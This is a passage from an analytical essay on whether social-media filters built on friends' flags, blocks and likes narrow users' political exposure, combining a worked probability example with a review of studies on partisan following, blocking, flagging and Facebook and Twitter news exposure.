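2. They flag posts and engage with them partly according to whether they agree.
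3. A filter built on these signals therefore removes more cross-cutting content than the alternatives would.
4. The loss persists or grows.
5. The loss does harm, for example by making people more extreme or more hostile to the other side.

The conclusion is that network-weighted visibility creates harmful filter bubbles.

Researchers have made much the same case about social media in general. *Can crowdsourcing rescue the social marketplace of ideas?* (2021) argues that people see more content that confirms what they already believe because their networks on Twitter and Facebook are like-minded, and because platforms rank posts by engagement and encourage users to block people whose content they dislike.

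Pariser's original argument relied more on the individual's own clicks. Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, objects that many recommendation systems pool the behavior of large numbers of users, so people are not alone in their bubbles, contrary to Pariser's claim. This objection is weaker against filters based on a user's network, because if the user's friends mostly agree with the user, pooling their reactions will not bring in much from outside.

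### What each part of the argument needs

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for a filter bubble, but alarm about filter bubbles requires all five. If each premise were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, there would be a 51 percent chance that the first three are all true and a 33 percent chance that all five are.

Dahlgren criticizes Pariser for treating the technological claim and the claim about society as one "chained argument". When challenged on the alarming claim, people can then retreat to one that is easy to defend, that two users get different results, and return to the alarming one later. The opposite mistake is to reject every premise because one fails. A study that finds no increase in hostility is evidence against the last premise, but the filter may still have removed many opposing posts.

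Some definitions of a filter bubble also require narrowing over time. Michiels and colleagues, quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025), define it as "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time". Under that definition, the argument for a bubble needs at least part of premise 4, because a single narrow feed does not show a decrease. *Logics of Filter Bubbles* (2026) formally separates the two questions by comparing a user's situation before and after a feed updates. A bubble forms if it is present only after the update, persists if it is present both before and after, and dissolves if it is present only before.

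Premise 3 has to be a comparison because a one-sided feed can have other causes. Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, simulated communities with no filter, where nobody preferred like-minded company. They still became one-sided because a small imbalance led some members to leave and regroup elsewhere, which made the imbalance worse. In the same model, filtering could keep mixed communities together.

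The last premise depends partly on political theory, so even complete data on what people see could not settle it. Pariser believed that democracy requires citizens to see things from one another's point of view. Dahlgren replies that representative democracy exists partly so that citizens don't have to monitor every issue that affects them, and that people who read only news they agree with can still vote, protest and petition.

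### An invented case

Suppose Fay has 50 active contacts, 40 of whom share her politics. Each contact flags 1 percent of the political posts they agree with and 6 percent of those they oppose. Fay's app hides a post once three contacts have flagged it, the number Nostr's standard suggests for blurring photos. These flag rates are invented, but Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) recorded similar ones in one mock feed in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*. People asked to flag offensive comments flagged 5 percent of mild criticisms of their own side and about 1 percent of mild criticisms of the other.

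The average number of flags on a post is the sum of each contact's chance of flagging it:

- A post from the other side gets 40 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.01 = 2.5 flags.
- A post from Fay's own side gets 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.06 = 1 flag.

Both averages are below three, but some posts will get more flags than average. If many people each have a small chance of flagging a post, and they decide independently, the number of flags approximately follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events. With an average of *λ* flags, the probability of exactly *k* flags is:

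P(*k* flags) = *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! is 1). A post remains visible if it gets zero, one or two flags. Subtracting those three probabilities from 1 gives the probability that the app hides it:

P(hidden) = 1 − *e*^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2)

For a post from the other side, this is 1 − 0.082 × (1 + 2.5 + 3.125), or 46 percent. For a post from Fay's own side, it is 1 − 0.368 × (1 + 1 + 0.5), or 8 percent. An exact calculation gives the same rounded figures.

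Suppose the app has 100 political posts it could show Fay, 30 of them from the other side. The filter keeps about 16 of those 30 and 64 of the 70 from her own side. The opposing share of her feed falls from 30 percent to 20 percent.

Each of Fay's contacts flags only 6 percent of opposing posts, but the threshold magnifies their bias. Opposing posts get two and a half times as many flags on average, but the app is almost six times as likely to hide them.

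### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows what happens when one feature of the case changes and everything else stays the same.

| Case | Opposing posts hidden | Own-side posts hidden | Opposing share of feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay's original network | 46% | 8% | 20% |
| 25 contacts on each side | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| Every contact flags 2% of all posts | 8% | 8% | 30% |
| Only half the contacts see each post | 13% | 1% | 27% |

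With 25 contacts on each side, posts from either side get an average of 1.75 flags. Fay's contacts are just as partisan as before, but their biases cancel out, so her feed stays balanced. However, the app hides more posts in total, about 26 out of 100 instead of 19.

If every contact flags 2 percent of all posts regardless of politics, each post gets an average of one flag, even though Fay's network is still lopsided. When the two sides flag equally readily, the slant therefore requires both homophily and partisan flagging. If one side flags more, even an evenly split network can produce a slant. Suppose Fay has 25 contacts on each side, and those on the other side flag only 2 percent of the posts they oppose, while her allies still flag 6 percent. The app would then hide 26 percent of opposing posts and 4 percent of posts from her own side.

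The original case also assumes that all 50 contacts see every post. If a random half see each one, the average number of flags halves and the opposing share falls only to 27 percent. The narrowing depends heavily on how many friends read the same posts, which can't be inferred from the number of contacts. The result would also change if friends influenced one another's decisions, which the case assumes are independent. If someone in a group chat urges the others to report a post, it can get three flags at once.

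If 10 percent of people on each political side flag an abusive post, it gets an average of five flags and the app hides it 88 percent of the time, whether the user's network is mixed or lopsided. This is the best case for the rule because it removes most abuse without favoring either side, but it requires people on both sides to recognize the same posts as abusive.

Some kinds of opposing posts can also disappear much more often than others, even if the average flag rate stays the same. Suppose that half of the opposing posts are civil and half are harsh, and that Fay's allies flag 2 percent of the civil posts and 10 percent of the harsh ones. The average is still 6 percent, but the app would hide 6 percent of the civil posts and 78 percent of the harsh ones. Opposing posts would make up 21 percent of Fay's feed, about the same as the earlier 20 percent, but she would lose few of the other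 side's civil arguments.

### If everyone's flags counted

A filter can also combine flags from the whole site and hide the same posts for everyone. Suppose 70 percent of the site's users are on Fay's side and 30 percent are on the other. The site hides a post if three out of 50 users flag it, and those 50 match the population, with 35 from the majority and 15 from the minority. Flag rates are the same as in Fay's original case.

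A minority post gets an average of 35 × 0.06 + 15 × 0.01 = 2.25 flags, and a majority post gets 35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.06 = 1.25. The site hides 39 percent of minority posts and 13 percent of majority posts from every reader, including members of the minority.

Gus belongs to that minority, and 40 of his 50 contacts share his politics. If he and Fay start from the same 100 posts, 70 from the majority and 30 from the minority, the share of posts from the other side in each person's feed is:

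| Reader | No filter | Friends' flags | Site-wide flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay (majority) | 30% | 20% | 23% |
| Gus (minority) | 70% | 58% | 77% |

Relying on friends narrows what Fay sees by ten percentage points compared with no filter, but by only three compared with site-wide flags. Site-wide flags would produce the other seven points because the general population also leans her way. Attributing all ten points to the social graph therefore overstates its effect.

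For Gus, the gap between the two filters is much larger, and the percentages are misleading. Site-wide flags raise the opposing share of his feed from 70 to 77 percent, but they do so by hiding posts from his own side. He sees only 18 of the minority's 30 posts, compared with 28 when his friends do the flagging. This loss of minority posts is the tyranny of the majority that Massa and Avesani warned of, though if the two sides were the same size, a site-wide filter would hide 26 percent of each side's posts.

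In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu (2025) show that rules that ignore politics can still disadvantage a minority. In their mathematical model, a platform removes only toxic posts, which gives the remaining posts a larger audience. That audience is mostly friendly to majority authors, but minority authors meet more hostility and may stop posting. When the two groups are very unequal in size and dislike each other strongly, members of the minority end up seeing fewer posts from their own side, even though the platform removed no civil posts. Bao and Liu also warn that relying on user flags could make this worse if members of a dominant group report unpopular opinions as toxic. Fay's example leaves out these effects because its supply of posts is fixed.

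Site-wide hiding shows everyone the same version of a conversation, an advantage that these percentages don't capture. Gürkan, Almarzouq and Murugaraj (2023), in *Personalized Content Moderation and Emergent Outcomes*, give the example of an insulting comment about vaccinated people and a reply that says it "makes sense". If a reader's personal filter removes only the comment, that reader sees a reply with nothing to explain it, while others see the whole exchange. Gürkan et al. call this "asymmetric information loss" and simulated it on about 26,000 comments from two Reddit communities.

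Their simulation removed comments that an automated toxicity detector scored highly, so it did not test friends' flags. Their claim that personal filters could foster echo chambers is weak because it relies on changes in the 100 most common words, which were large only at very strict settings. A change in vocabulary is also a poor guide to which opinions have disappeared. The concern about broken conversations is more convincing, and it would apply to Fay and Gus if they tried to discuss the same thread.

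### Hiding posts and promoting them

Friends' engagement can also produce a slant. Suppose each of Fay's contacts likes 10 percent of the posts they agree with and none of those they oppose. A post from her own side then gets four likes on average, and a post from the other side gets one, so a feed ranked by likes would put her own side's posts first.

But Fay can still reach a lower-ranked post by scrolling further, searching for it or visiting the author's profile. There is also a 65 percent chance that at least one of her ten opposing contacts likes a given post from their side, and an app that gives enough weight to a single like could move that post up. Under the flagging rule, once three people have flagged a post, nobody's approval can bring it back, unless the app has a rule like Scuttlebutt's that lets one friend's support override another's objection.

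Hiding a post also removes the evidence Fay would need to notice a mistake. In a 2011 TED talk (transcript on Digitalcast), Pariser complained that "you don't actually see what gets edited out". A hidden post leaves no gap in the feed, so Fay can't tell whether her friends removed a scam or a good argument. She didn't choose which posts her friends flagged, whereas a Mastodon user who mutes an account chooses to remove it from their home feed and public timelines, and can set the mute to expire. An app could solve much of this problem by leaving a notice that Fay can tap to see the post, as with a blurred photo.

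Ranking a post lower can still hide it nearly as effectively as removing it, because most people never look for a post they don't know exists. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how platforms reduce the reach of posts that they consider harmful but don't want to delete. YouTube leaves such videos available to people who search for them or subscribe to the channel. The company reported that nonsubscribers in the United States spent 70 percent less time on average watching these videos through recommendations, though outsiders can hardly check that figure. Lower ranking has the greatest advantage over removal for people who already suspect that something is missing, because they can still find it.

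## Whether people connect, share and flag by agreement

Fay's case assumed that 80 percent of her contacts share her politics and that they flag opposing posts six times as readily as agreeable ones. Researchers have studied how real people behave, mostly on Twitter (now X) and mostly among Americans who follow politics closely.

### Following and ignoring

A record of who follows whom can show that connected users tend to share a party, but not why. Two Democrats may be connected because they live in the same city, or because Twitter suggested one to the other. To isolate the effect of party, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, built automated accounts with human-looking profiles, identical except for which party they favored and how strongly. They then decided at random which account would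 follow each of 842 Twitter users. Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party, and this preference was equally strong among Democrats and Republicans.

The gap was 9.3 percentage points. With the ratio, this implies that about 14 percent of users followed back an ally and about 5 percent an opponent, so most users didn't follow back in either case. If someone met equal numbers from each side and accepted them at those rates, about three-quarters of their ties would be with their own side, and assortativity would be close to 0.5. Fay's 80 percent is therefore believable for someone who connects with strangers on a political platform. It may be too high for others, because the researchers recruited only people who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC. They had also planned to follow 6,000 users, but Twitter stopped their accounts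 after two days.

To look into the reasons, Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, ran a larger experiment in which they followed 3,013 users from accounts that either looked human or were clearly identified as bots. Users favored accounts that shared their politics over opposing ones by 18 percentage points when the accounts looked human, but by only about 5 points when they were bots. People in a pretest had expected both kinds of account to be equally informative, so users who wanted only agreeable posts would have had little reason to treat them differently. Much of the preference therefore seems to be social, which supports Nguyen's complaint that people choose contacts as friends and then rely on them for news. Comparisons with politically neutral accounts showed that liking for one's own side and aversion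 to the other contributed about equally.

Many Facebook friendships begin in families, schools and workplaces rather than with requests from strangers, and many of them cross party lines. Few people reject a relative's friend request over politics. Existing relationships can also matter more than party when people decide whom to answer. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* includes an online experiment, with about 800 participants, on whether people reply to someone who corrects them. A prior social connection raised the stated likelihood of replying by 8 percentage points. Shared party had no detectable effect, although the estimate leaves room for a modest one. This is evidence that people pay attention across party lines, but not that they approve of what they read, since a reply can be hostile.

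A feed that weights posts by what a user's network does may make less use of ties between people who disagree than the number of those ties suggests. Cousins and former classmates are often weak ties, and a rule like Meta's closeness threshold ignores the reactions of distant acquaintances.

### Sharing and endorsing

Even when opponents are connected, they may keep quiet about politics. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) combined a field study of 1,308 Twitter users with two online experiments, each with more than 1,600 participants. They found that partisan users share agreeable political news partly because they expect like-minded followers to approve, and hold news back to avoid upsetting followers who disagree.

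This complicates Fay's example, in which each contact behaves the same whoever else is in the network. Her ten opposing contacts might like fewer posts from their own side if they know most of their mutual friends would object. They could then supply much less than 20 percent of the political endorsements, even though they make up 20 percent of her network.

In experiments published in 2014, Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood found that social endorsements can outweigh a news source's party label when people choose what to read. A conservative might open a story from a liberal outlet because other people recommended it. Promoting posts based on network activity could therefore lead people to read stories from the other political side, provided that someone in their network recommends them. The argument for filter bubbles depends on which stories people endorse, which these experiments did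 not study.

### Blocking

Blocking an opponent usually prevents later contact, whereas ignoring them leaves it possible. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments with automated accounts much like those in the follow-back studies. In December 2020, shortly after the US presidential election, their accounts followed 2,010 users, who were about 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. In spring 2022, they repeated the test on about 2,000 users with a politically neutral account added. Users were about 4 times as likely to block an opponent as a neutral account, and they blocked allies and neutral accounts at similar rates.

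Despite these large multiples, more than nine in ten people blocked nobody. The reported gaps imply that about 6 percent of users in the first experiment blocked an opponent, compared with half a percent who blocked an ally. In the second, about 9 percent blocked an opponent and 2 percent blocked a neutral account. Opponents in the second experiment had a follow-back rate about 7 percentage points lower than neutral accounts and a block rate about 7 points higher, so politics affected the two decisions by similar amounts. Blocking has the larger multiple because people rarely block neutral accounts.

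Even low blocking rates can matter when software passes blocks on to other users. Suppose an opposing account follows all 40 of Fay's like-minded contacts, and each contact has a 6 percent chance of blocking it. If they decide independently, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them blocks it. For an account from Fay's own side, which each contact has a 0.5 percent chance of blocking, the chance is 18 percent. Under a rule like Scuttlebutt's, one contact's block keeps an account's posts off Fay's device if none of her friends follows it.

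To find out why people block, Martel and colleagues also ran survey experiments in which participants imagined that an account had just followed them. Of 1,240 participants, 96 chose to block it. The most common main reason, given by 27 percent of them, was never wanting to see what the account posted. Only 5 percent mainly wanted to stop the account from seeing their own posts. Martel and colleagues conclude that people block mostly to curate their feeds and not because of political identity in itself. The survey supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the profiles contained no posts. People who blocked an account over its content had to guess that content from the profile, and in two of the three profiles the most informative detail was support for a party.

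Blocks on Bluesky are public, so researchers can study the ones people make unprompted. Galbiati, Bono and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Blocking Whom?*, examined about 3.1 million blocks from the summer of 2024. Fewer than 9 percent of the 2.6 million users in the data blocked anyone in that period. Only about 5 percent of blocks came within a week of a follow, like, repost or reply between the blocker and the target. The figure rose to about 22 percent when the researchers added pairs who had both interacted with the same third user, excluding third users who were among the most highly connected.

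Most blocks on Bluesky are therefore of people the blocker has not visibly interacted with recently. The blocker may have read the person's posts without reacting, which such data would not show, or may know the person only by reputation. An app that hides accounts because a user's friends blocked them would often rely on the friends' opinions of near-strangers. In the Twitter experiments, every account first followed the user, which is a less common situation.

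### Flags from ordinary users

Users are supposed to flag posts that break a rule or are false, so a conscientious user should sometimes flag an ally. Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues tested whether users do this in *Censoring Political Opposition Online*. They asked Americans for their views on abortion and, two weeks later, invited the same people to help moderate an online forum, without mentioning the connection. In the second of three studies, 540 participants read 28 comments, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and recommended which to delete. Half the comments on each side contained offensive language.

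Participants deleted 32 percent of the comments that opposed their position and 21 percent of those that supported it. The comments had supposedly been written by two people, and 21 percent of participants voted to ban the opponent while 15 percent voted to ban the ally. The bias was strongest among people who felt that the cause was part of who they were. Those one standard deviation above the average on this measure deleted 36 percent of opposing comments and 19 percent of supporting ones.

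Offensive language affected deletion much more than politics did. Participants deleted 47 percent of offensive comments and 6 percent of inoffensive ones. To compare the two more closely in the third study, on gun rights, the researchers wrote each comment in two versions, one with insulting phrases added and one without. Across the three studies, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that people were more likely to delete opposing comments even when the comments were courteous.

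The participants were ordinary people doing a moderator's job, so they had to decide about every comment, whereas someone reading a feed can scroll past. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to normal use in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*. They showed 2,380 Americans a page of 80 headlines and asked them to flag any they thought false or misleading and explain why in writing. Sixty of the headlines were political, split evenly between true and false and between those favorable to Democrats and to Republicans. The other 20 were about entertainment.

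The results can be converted into odds, the chance that someone flags a headline divided by the chance that they don't. The odds of a flag were about 1.25 times as high for headlines that went against the participant's party as for headlines that favored it, whether the headlines were true or false. Falsehood had a much larger effect, with odds nearly five times as high for false headlines as for true ones with the same slant.

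Nearly a third of participants flagged nothing, while the more politically motivated half produced two-thirds of all flags. The researchers measured motivation by dislike of the other party, extremity on issues and political knowledge. The more motivated half was more biased against the other side but also more accurate. Of its flags, 77 percent were on false headlines, compared with 62 percent for the less motivated half and 37.5 percent expected from random flagging. Removing this group would have reduced bias but also lost most of the correct flags.

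Participants knew that they were supposed to look for falsehoods, and people on a real platform might use the button to punish opponents. Martel and colleagues therefore also studied the first five months of Twitter's Community Notes, in which volunteers flag misleading tweets and write notes to explain the problem. Professional fact-checkers assessed 461 of the flagged tweets, and separate raters judged which party each favored. The volunteers' flags on these tweets fell as follows:

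| Fact-checkers' verdict | Tweet went against the flagger's side | Tweet favored the flagger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 67.1% | 11.8% |
| Not misleading | 16.2% | 4.8% |

Fact-checkers agreed with most of the flags, but the volunteers flagged five times as many opposing tweets as agreeable ones, a much larger imbalance than in the survey. One reason may be that survey participants all saw the same balanced page, while the volunteers chose what to examine. The table doesn't include how many tweets of each kind the volunteers read. The five-to-one ratio would understate how much more likely they were to flag an opposing tweet they read if they mostly followed allies and so saw few opposing tweets, and overstate it if they went looking for opponents' mistakes.

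Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand had found the same pattern in an earlier study of this program, which Twitter then called Birdwatch. Volunteers were more likely to flag tweets from the other political side, and more likely to rate a note as high quality when someone on their own side had written it. According to MIT Sloan, the team had 57 of the flagged tweets checked, and 86 percent were judged misleading by at least one professional fact-checker. This is a lenient standard, because only one of several fact-checkers had to agree.

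### Moderators and shared blocklists

Moderators have more power than people who flag, because one moderator's decision can remove a comment for everyone. On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit. Justin Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan studied removals in more than a hundred subreddits about particular places. Dataconomy (2024) reports that they analyzed over 600 million comments and scored people from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). Users averaged 58 and moderators 62.

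Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own, and that this happened on both sides. The researchers estimated political leanings with a model, so some of the estimates will be wrong. On average, the leanings of users and moderators differed only slightly. A community can choose moderators who are fairly typical of its members and still lose dissenting comments, because the bias lies in what the moderators remove.

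This is good evidence that giving volunteers the power to remove posts doesn't make removal neutral. It is weaker evidence about friends' flags, because a subreddit's moderators decide for all its readers, much as a platform does on a larger scale, and a biased moderator can remove a post without a second or third person agreeing.

Mastodon's moderators can block entire servers, and some publish their blocklists for others to copy. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) found that only 364 of the servers it examined, about 20 percent, shared their blocklists publicly, and fewer than half of those gave explicit reasons. Some widely used lists, such as Garden Fence, include domains that several moderation communities consider harmful, which should reduce the influence of any one group's grudges. This offers less protection when the communities are like-minded,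 since they could share the same prejudice.

On Bluesky, ordinary users can publish blocklists. *Open or Blocked Skies?* reports that different blocklists target different types of accounts and behavior, and that blocking has a limited effect on the social graph and doesn't make blocked users less popular or less active. This suggests that blocking does little to reduce a user's reach across the whole platform, but a blocked user can still disappear from the feeds of one political camp.

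There is less evidence about labels. Singh and colleagues audited Bluesky's own labeler and left the question of how independent labelers complement or contradict it to later research. It is therefore still unclear whether people subscribe to labelers who share their politics, and how much those labelers disagree about the same post.

### Biased flaggers or worse posts?

All this evidence of unequal flagging could mean that people judge opponents more harshly or that one side's posts deserve more flags. Often both are true, and the flag totals don't show how much each contributes.

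Suppose 20 percent of one side's posts are abusive and 10 percent of the other's, and every user flags 30 percent of abusive posts and 1 percent of civil ones, whatever their politics. Each user would then flag 6.8 percent of the first side's posts and 3.9 percent of the second's. The first side would get 1.7 times as many flags per post without any political bias among users. A filter that hid more of that side's posts would reduce the share of cross-cutting content its opponents see, even though it was working as intended.

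In Martel and colleagues' blocking experiments, Democrats in 2020 were 26 times as likely to block a Republican account as a Democratic one, while Republicans were only about 3 times as likely to block a Democratic account as a Republican one. The extra blocking by Democrats probably came from what the accounts shared rather than from Democrats being less tolerant. The accounts had been retweeting news, and the Republican ones had shared material from outlets with lower quality ratings and slightly more toxic language. In the survey, where the profiles had no posts, the difference between the parties was smaller and no longer statistically detectable, but participants were still about 3 times as likely to block an opponent as a neutral account.

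In the first abortion study, pro-life participants were more biased than pro-choice ones, and in the second the two groups were about equally biased. Ashokkumar and colleagues suggest that pro-choice Americans felt more threatened by the time of the second study, which followed Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. They give a simpler explanation in a footnote. The pro-choice comments in the first study may have been more offensive than the pro-life ones, so pro-life participants had more offensive opposing comments to judge. The second study had equal numbers of offensive comments on each side.

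Blocking on Bluesky reflects both agreement among users about whom to block and differences between individual users and their relationships. Galbiati and colleagues compared methods for predicting whom a user would block among the people they had recently interacted with. Ranking those people by how many blocks they had recently received put someone the user later blocked above someone the user didn't block about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This method uses no information about the blocker, so it works only because users partly agree about whom to block. The best models, which also used information about the blocker and the pair's history, reached 93 percent.

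Many people can block the same account even if it has not behaved badly. Galbiati and colleagues warn that an account may have been blocked many times because of controversy, coordinated reporting or a group's wish to exclude someone. *Open or Blocked Skies?* finds that the accounts people block are the most toxic on the platform and the most active, popular and political. A prominent, civil politician could be blocked as often as an obscure troll, for different reasons.

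The best way to tell bias from quality is to have both sides judge the same posts. If one side's posts are worse, people on both sides should flag them more, whereas biased people should flag the other side's posts more. The headline experiment used this design, so it could estimate the effects of truth and party separately. The gun-rights study also kept the argument the same while adding or removing insults.

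On a live platform, researchers could take a random sample of the posts that users saw, including those nobody flagged. A panel with equal numbers from each side would rate the posts for abuse and accuracy without knowing who had flagged what. The researchers would compare how often allies and opponents flagged posts with the same rating. A difference would be good evidence of bias. The Community Notes analysis started from flagged posts alone, so it left out the posts that people saw but did not flag.

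Even this design requires the panel to agree on what a bad post is. In another survey by Martel and colleagues, with 3,057 participants, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they would block people for false, nasty or racist content. Republicans were more likely to say they would do so for content that was "woke" or that questioned the existence of God. Fact-checkers can settle whether a headline is false, but whether doubting God deserves a flag isn't a question of fact, so different standards for such posts may be the same thing as political bias.

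### What the model can use

Suppose a rule hides a post after a set number of a user's friends flag it. The easiest input to estimate is the political mix of the user's contacts, which a platform or researcher can estimate from the social graph. The follow-back experiments make it plausible that a strong majority of a user's contacts on a network like Twitter share the user's politics, but it would be a mistake to apply the same figure to Facebook.

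How much more readily people flagged opponents varied widely across the studies. In the headline survey, the odds of flagging were only 1.25 times as high for opposing headlines, and in the abortion study, participants deleted about 1.6 times as many opposing comments as agreeing ones. Among Community Notes volunteers, the ratio of flags was five to one, close to what Enock, Margetts and Bright recorded for mild criticism. Fay's ratio of six is at the high end. If her contacts flagged 3.8 percent of opposing posts and 2.4 percent of agreeing ones, the total number of flags would be almost the same, but the opposing share of her feed would fall from 30 percent to 27 percent rather than to 20 percent. The filter would hide 26 percent of opposing posts and 15 percent of those from her own side.

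How often people flag anything is much less certain. Participants in the headline survey flagged about 8 percent of what they saw, but researchers had paid them and asked them to look for problems. Of the 4,025 people who applied to join Community Notes and were accepted, 74 percent wrote no notes. Ordinary users probably flag far less than the survey participants did, and if they flag rarely enough, hardly any post would get three flags from friends.

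Three other inputs are missing from these studies. They don't measure how many of a user's contacts see the same post, which platforms could work out from their own records. They don't show whether friends flag independently or copy one another. And they show little about how people respond to friends' posts, because almost all the participants were judging strangers. Someone who would flag a stranger's post about immigration might leave the same post alone if a friend had shared it, or might be angrier.

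## Whether relying on the network narrows what people see

If people connect with, share and flag things partly because they agree or disagree with them, a filter built on friends' reactions starts with slanted material. Whether the filter narrows a feed also depends on what the feed is compared with, and researchers have used several baselines for Facebook and Twitter.

### What friends share and what ranking removes

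In the first large measurement, Facebook researchers Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) studied news links that Americans shared between July 2014 and January 2015. For *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, they used software to select about 226,000 articles on politics, world affairs and the economy that people had shared at least 100 times. They scored each article by the average politics of the people who shared it, so an article counted as conservative if mostly conservatives shared it, regardless of its content.

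For users who stated their politics, they then worked out how much of the news came from the other side at each stage on the way to a click:

| Articles | Cross-cutting share, liberals | Cross-cutting share, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown in the News Feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

Ranking removed about one percentage point relative to everything the user's friends shared. Facebook concluded that people's choices of friends and links mattered more than its algorithm did. But the same figures count against feeds that rely on friends, because in both columns the largest drop is between random users and friends. A network-weighted feed would keep that drop and add to it.

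This argument has two limits. First, nobody uses a feed of random people's links, and a platform that adds strangers' posts chooses ones it expects the user to like, so the realistic alternative to friends' posts may be much less balanced than the first row. Second, the ranking Facebook tested also relied on each user's own activity, so its small effect is weak evidence about a rule that ranks posts by friends' reactions.

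Users also vary widely around these averages. Among people who stated their politics, an average of 23 percent of friends with a stated affiliation were on the other side, but for a quarter of users the figure was below 9 percent. A feed that relies on friends could narrow what those users see much more than it would for others.

Bakshy and colleagues studied 10.1 million people who gave their politics on their Facebook profiles, which only 9 percent of American users did. These people may choose friends and news differently from the rest, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. The researchers also worked for Facebook, which had an interest in finding that its users were responsible for any narrowing. The ranking effect is so small that minor differences in reporting matter. For liberals and conservatives together, the researchers put the cross-cutting share at 29.5 percent of what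 friends posted and 28.5 percent of what the News Feed showed, a loss of 1 point. Facebook's (2015) announcement gave the second figure as 28.9 percent, which makes the loss 0.6 points.

### Segregated audiences

Averages across individual users can miss news that only one side sees. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election to compare the political news that could have appeared in users' feeds, the news that did appear, and the news that users engaged with. Audience segregation was high for the first group, higher for the second, and highest for the third. The study also found that a substantial part of the news was consumed only by conservatives.

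Researchers dispute whether ranking caused any of this rise. A letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), argues that the evidence does not show that ranking increased segregation overall, at least for that sample and period. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 Facebook study, makes the case at greater length in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*.

Part of the dispute is whether to count websites or individual articles. Suppose a newspaper publishes two articles, and 100 liberals see only the first while 100 conservatives see only the second. Segregation is 0 when measured by website, because both groups use the same news source, but 1 when measured by article, because they have no articles in common. Messing points out that research based on websites therefore understates how divided audiences are. Such research can also be wrong about the effect of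 a ranking system that shows people different articles from the same newspapers.

Messing adds that an experiment from the same election, by Guess and colleagues, found less political content from like-minded sources in Facebook's ranked feed than in a newest-first feed. So Facebook's ranking can seem to narrow what people see slightly when compared with everything their friends posted, yet seem less one-sided than a newest-first feed. But the second comparison doesn't prove that people saw more from their opponents, because a feed can show less like-minded political content by showing less political content overall.

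### Following whomever friends retweet

These Facebook studies don't isolate the effect of friends' endorsements. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) came closer by building one set of Twitter networks from endorsements and another from the platform's suggestions.

Researchers created 20 Twitter accounts before the 2022 US midterm elections. Each started by following one candidate in one of five close Senate races; ten accounts followed a Democrat and ten a Republican. Half of the accounts logged on twice a day and followed everyone Twitter suggested under "Who to Follow", usually four to six people each time. The other half ignored the suggestions. Instead, software read the latest 200 tweets from the people each account followed, twice a day, and listed everyone they had retweeted. It then followed six people from the list, picking at random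 but favoring those retweeted more often.

None of the accounts posted or liked anything. Each stopped following new people once it followed as many as a typical real follower of the same candidate, which took three to eight weeks. For comparison, the researchers examined 928 of those real followers.

The researchers judged the politics of the people these accounts followed by which political influencers each person retweeted about the election. Someone who gave at least 80 percent of these retweets to one side counted as left- or right-leaning, and everyone else as neutral. The table gives the average for each group. "Own side" means the party of the candidate the account started with.

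| Start and method of growth | Own side | E-I index | Density | Reciprocity | Tweets per year | Misleading tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, Twitter's suggestions | 40.5% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 2,401 | 0.076% |
| Democrat, friends' retweets | 51.2% | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 4,416 | 0.065% |
| Democrat, real followers | 46.7% | 0.07 | n/a | n/a | 1,478 | 0.11% |
| Republican, Twitter's suggestions | 19.6% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 1,920 | 0.21% |
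| Republican, friends' retweets | 78.9% | −0.58 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 5,228 | 0.74% |
| Republican, real followers | 42.5% | 0.15 | n/a | n/a | 1,431 | 0.62% |

In both parties, accounts that relied on friends' retweets ended up with the most uniform networks. The Republican gap was 59 percentage points, and right-leaning people dominated the network of every Republican account that grew through retweets. The Democratic gap was 11 points, which could be chance because one group had only five accounts and the other had four after Twitter suspended one.

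The E-I index subtracts the share of ties inside the group from the share outside it, so it runs from −1, when all of an account's ties are on its own side, to 1, when none are. It overstates ties across party lines, which is how Duskin and colleagues interpret higher values, because it appears to count neutral people as outsiders. Republican accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions had 19.6 percent of their ties on their own side, and 0.804 − 0.196 gives the published 0.61 only if everyone else is an outsider. Twitter may therefore have replaced many allies with people who rarely discuss politics. It also brought in some opponents, since two of the accounts that started with a Republican ended up following more people on the left than on the right.

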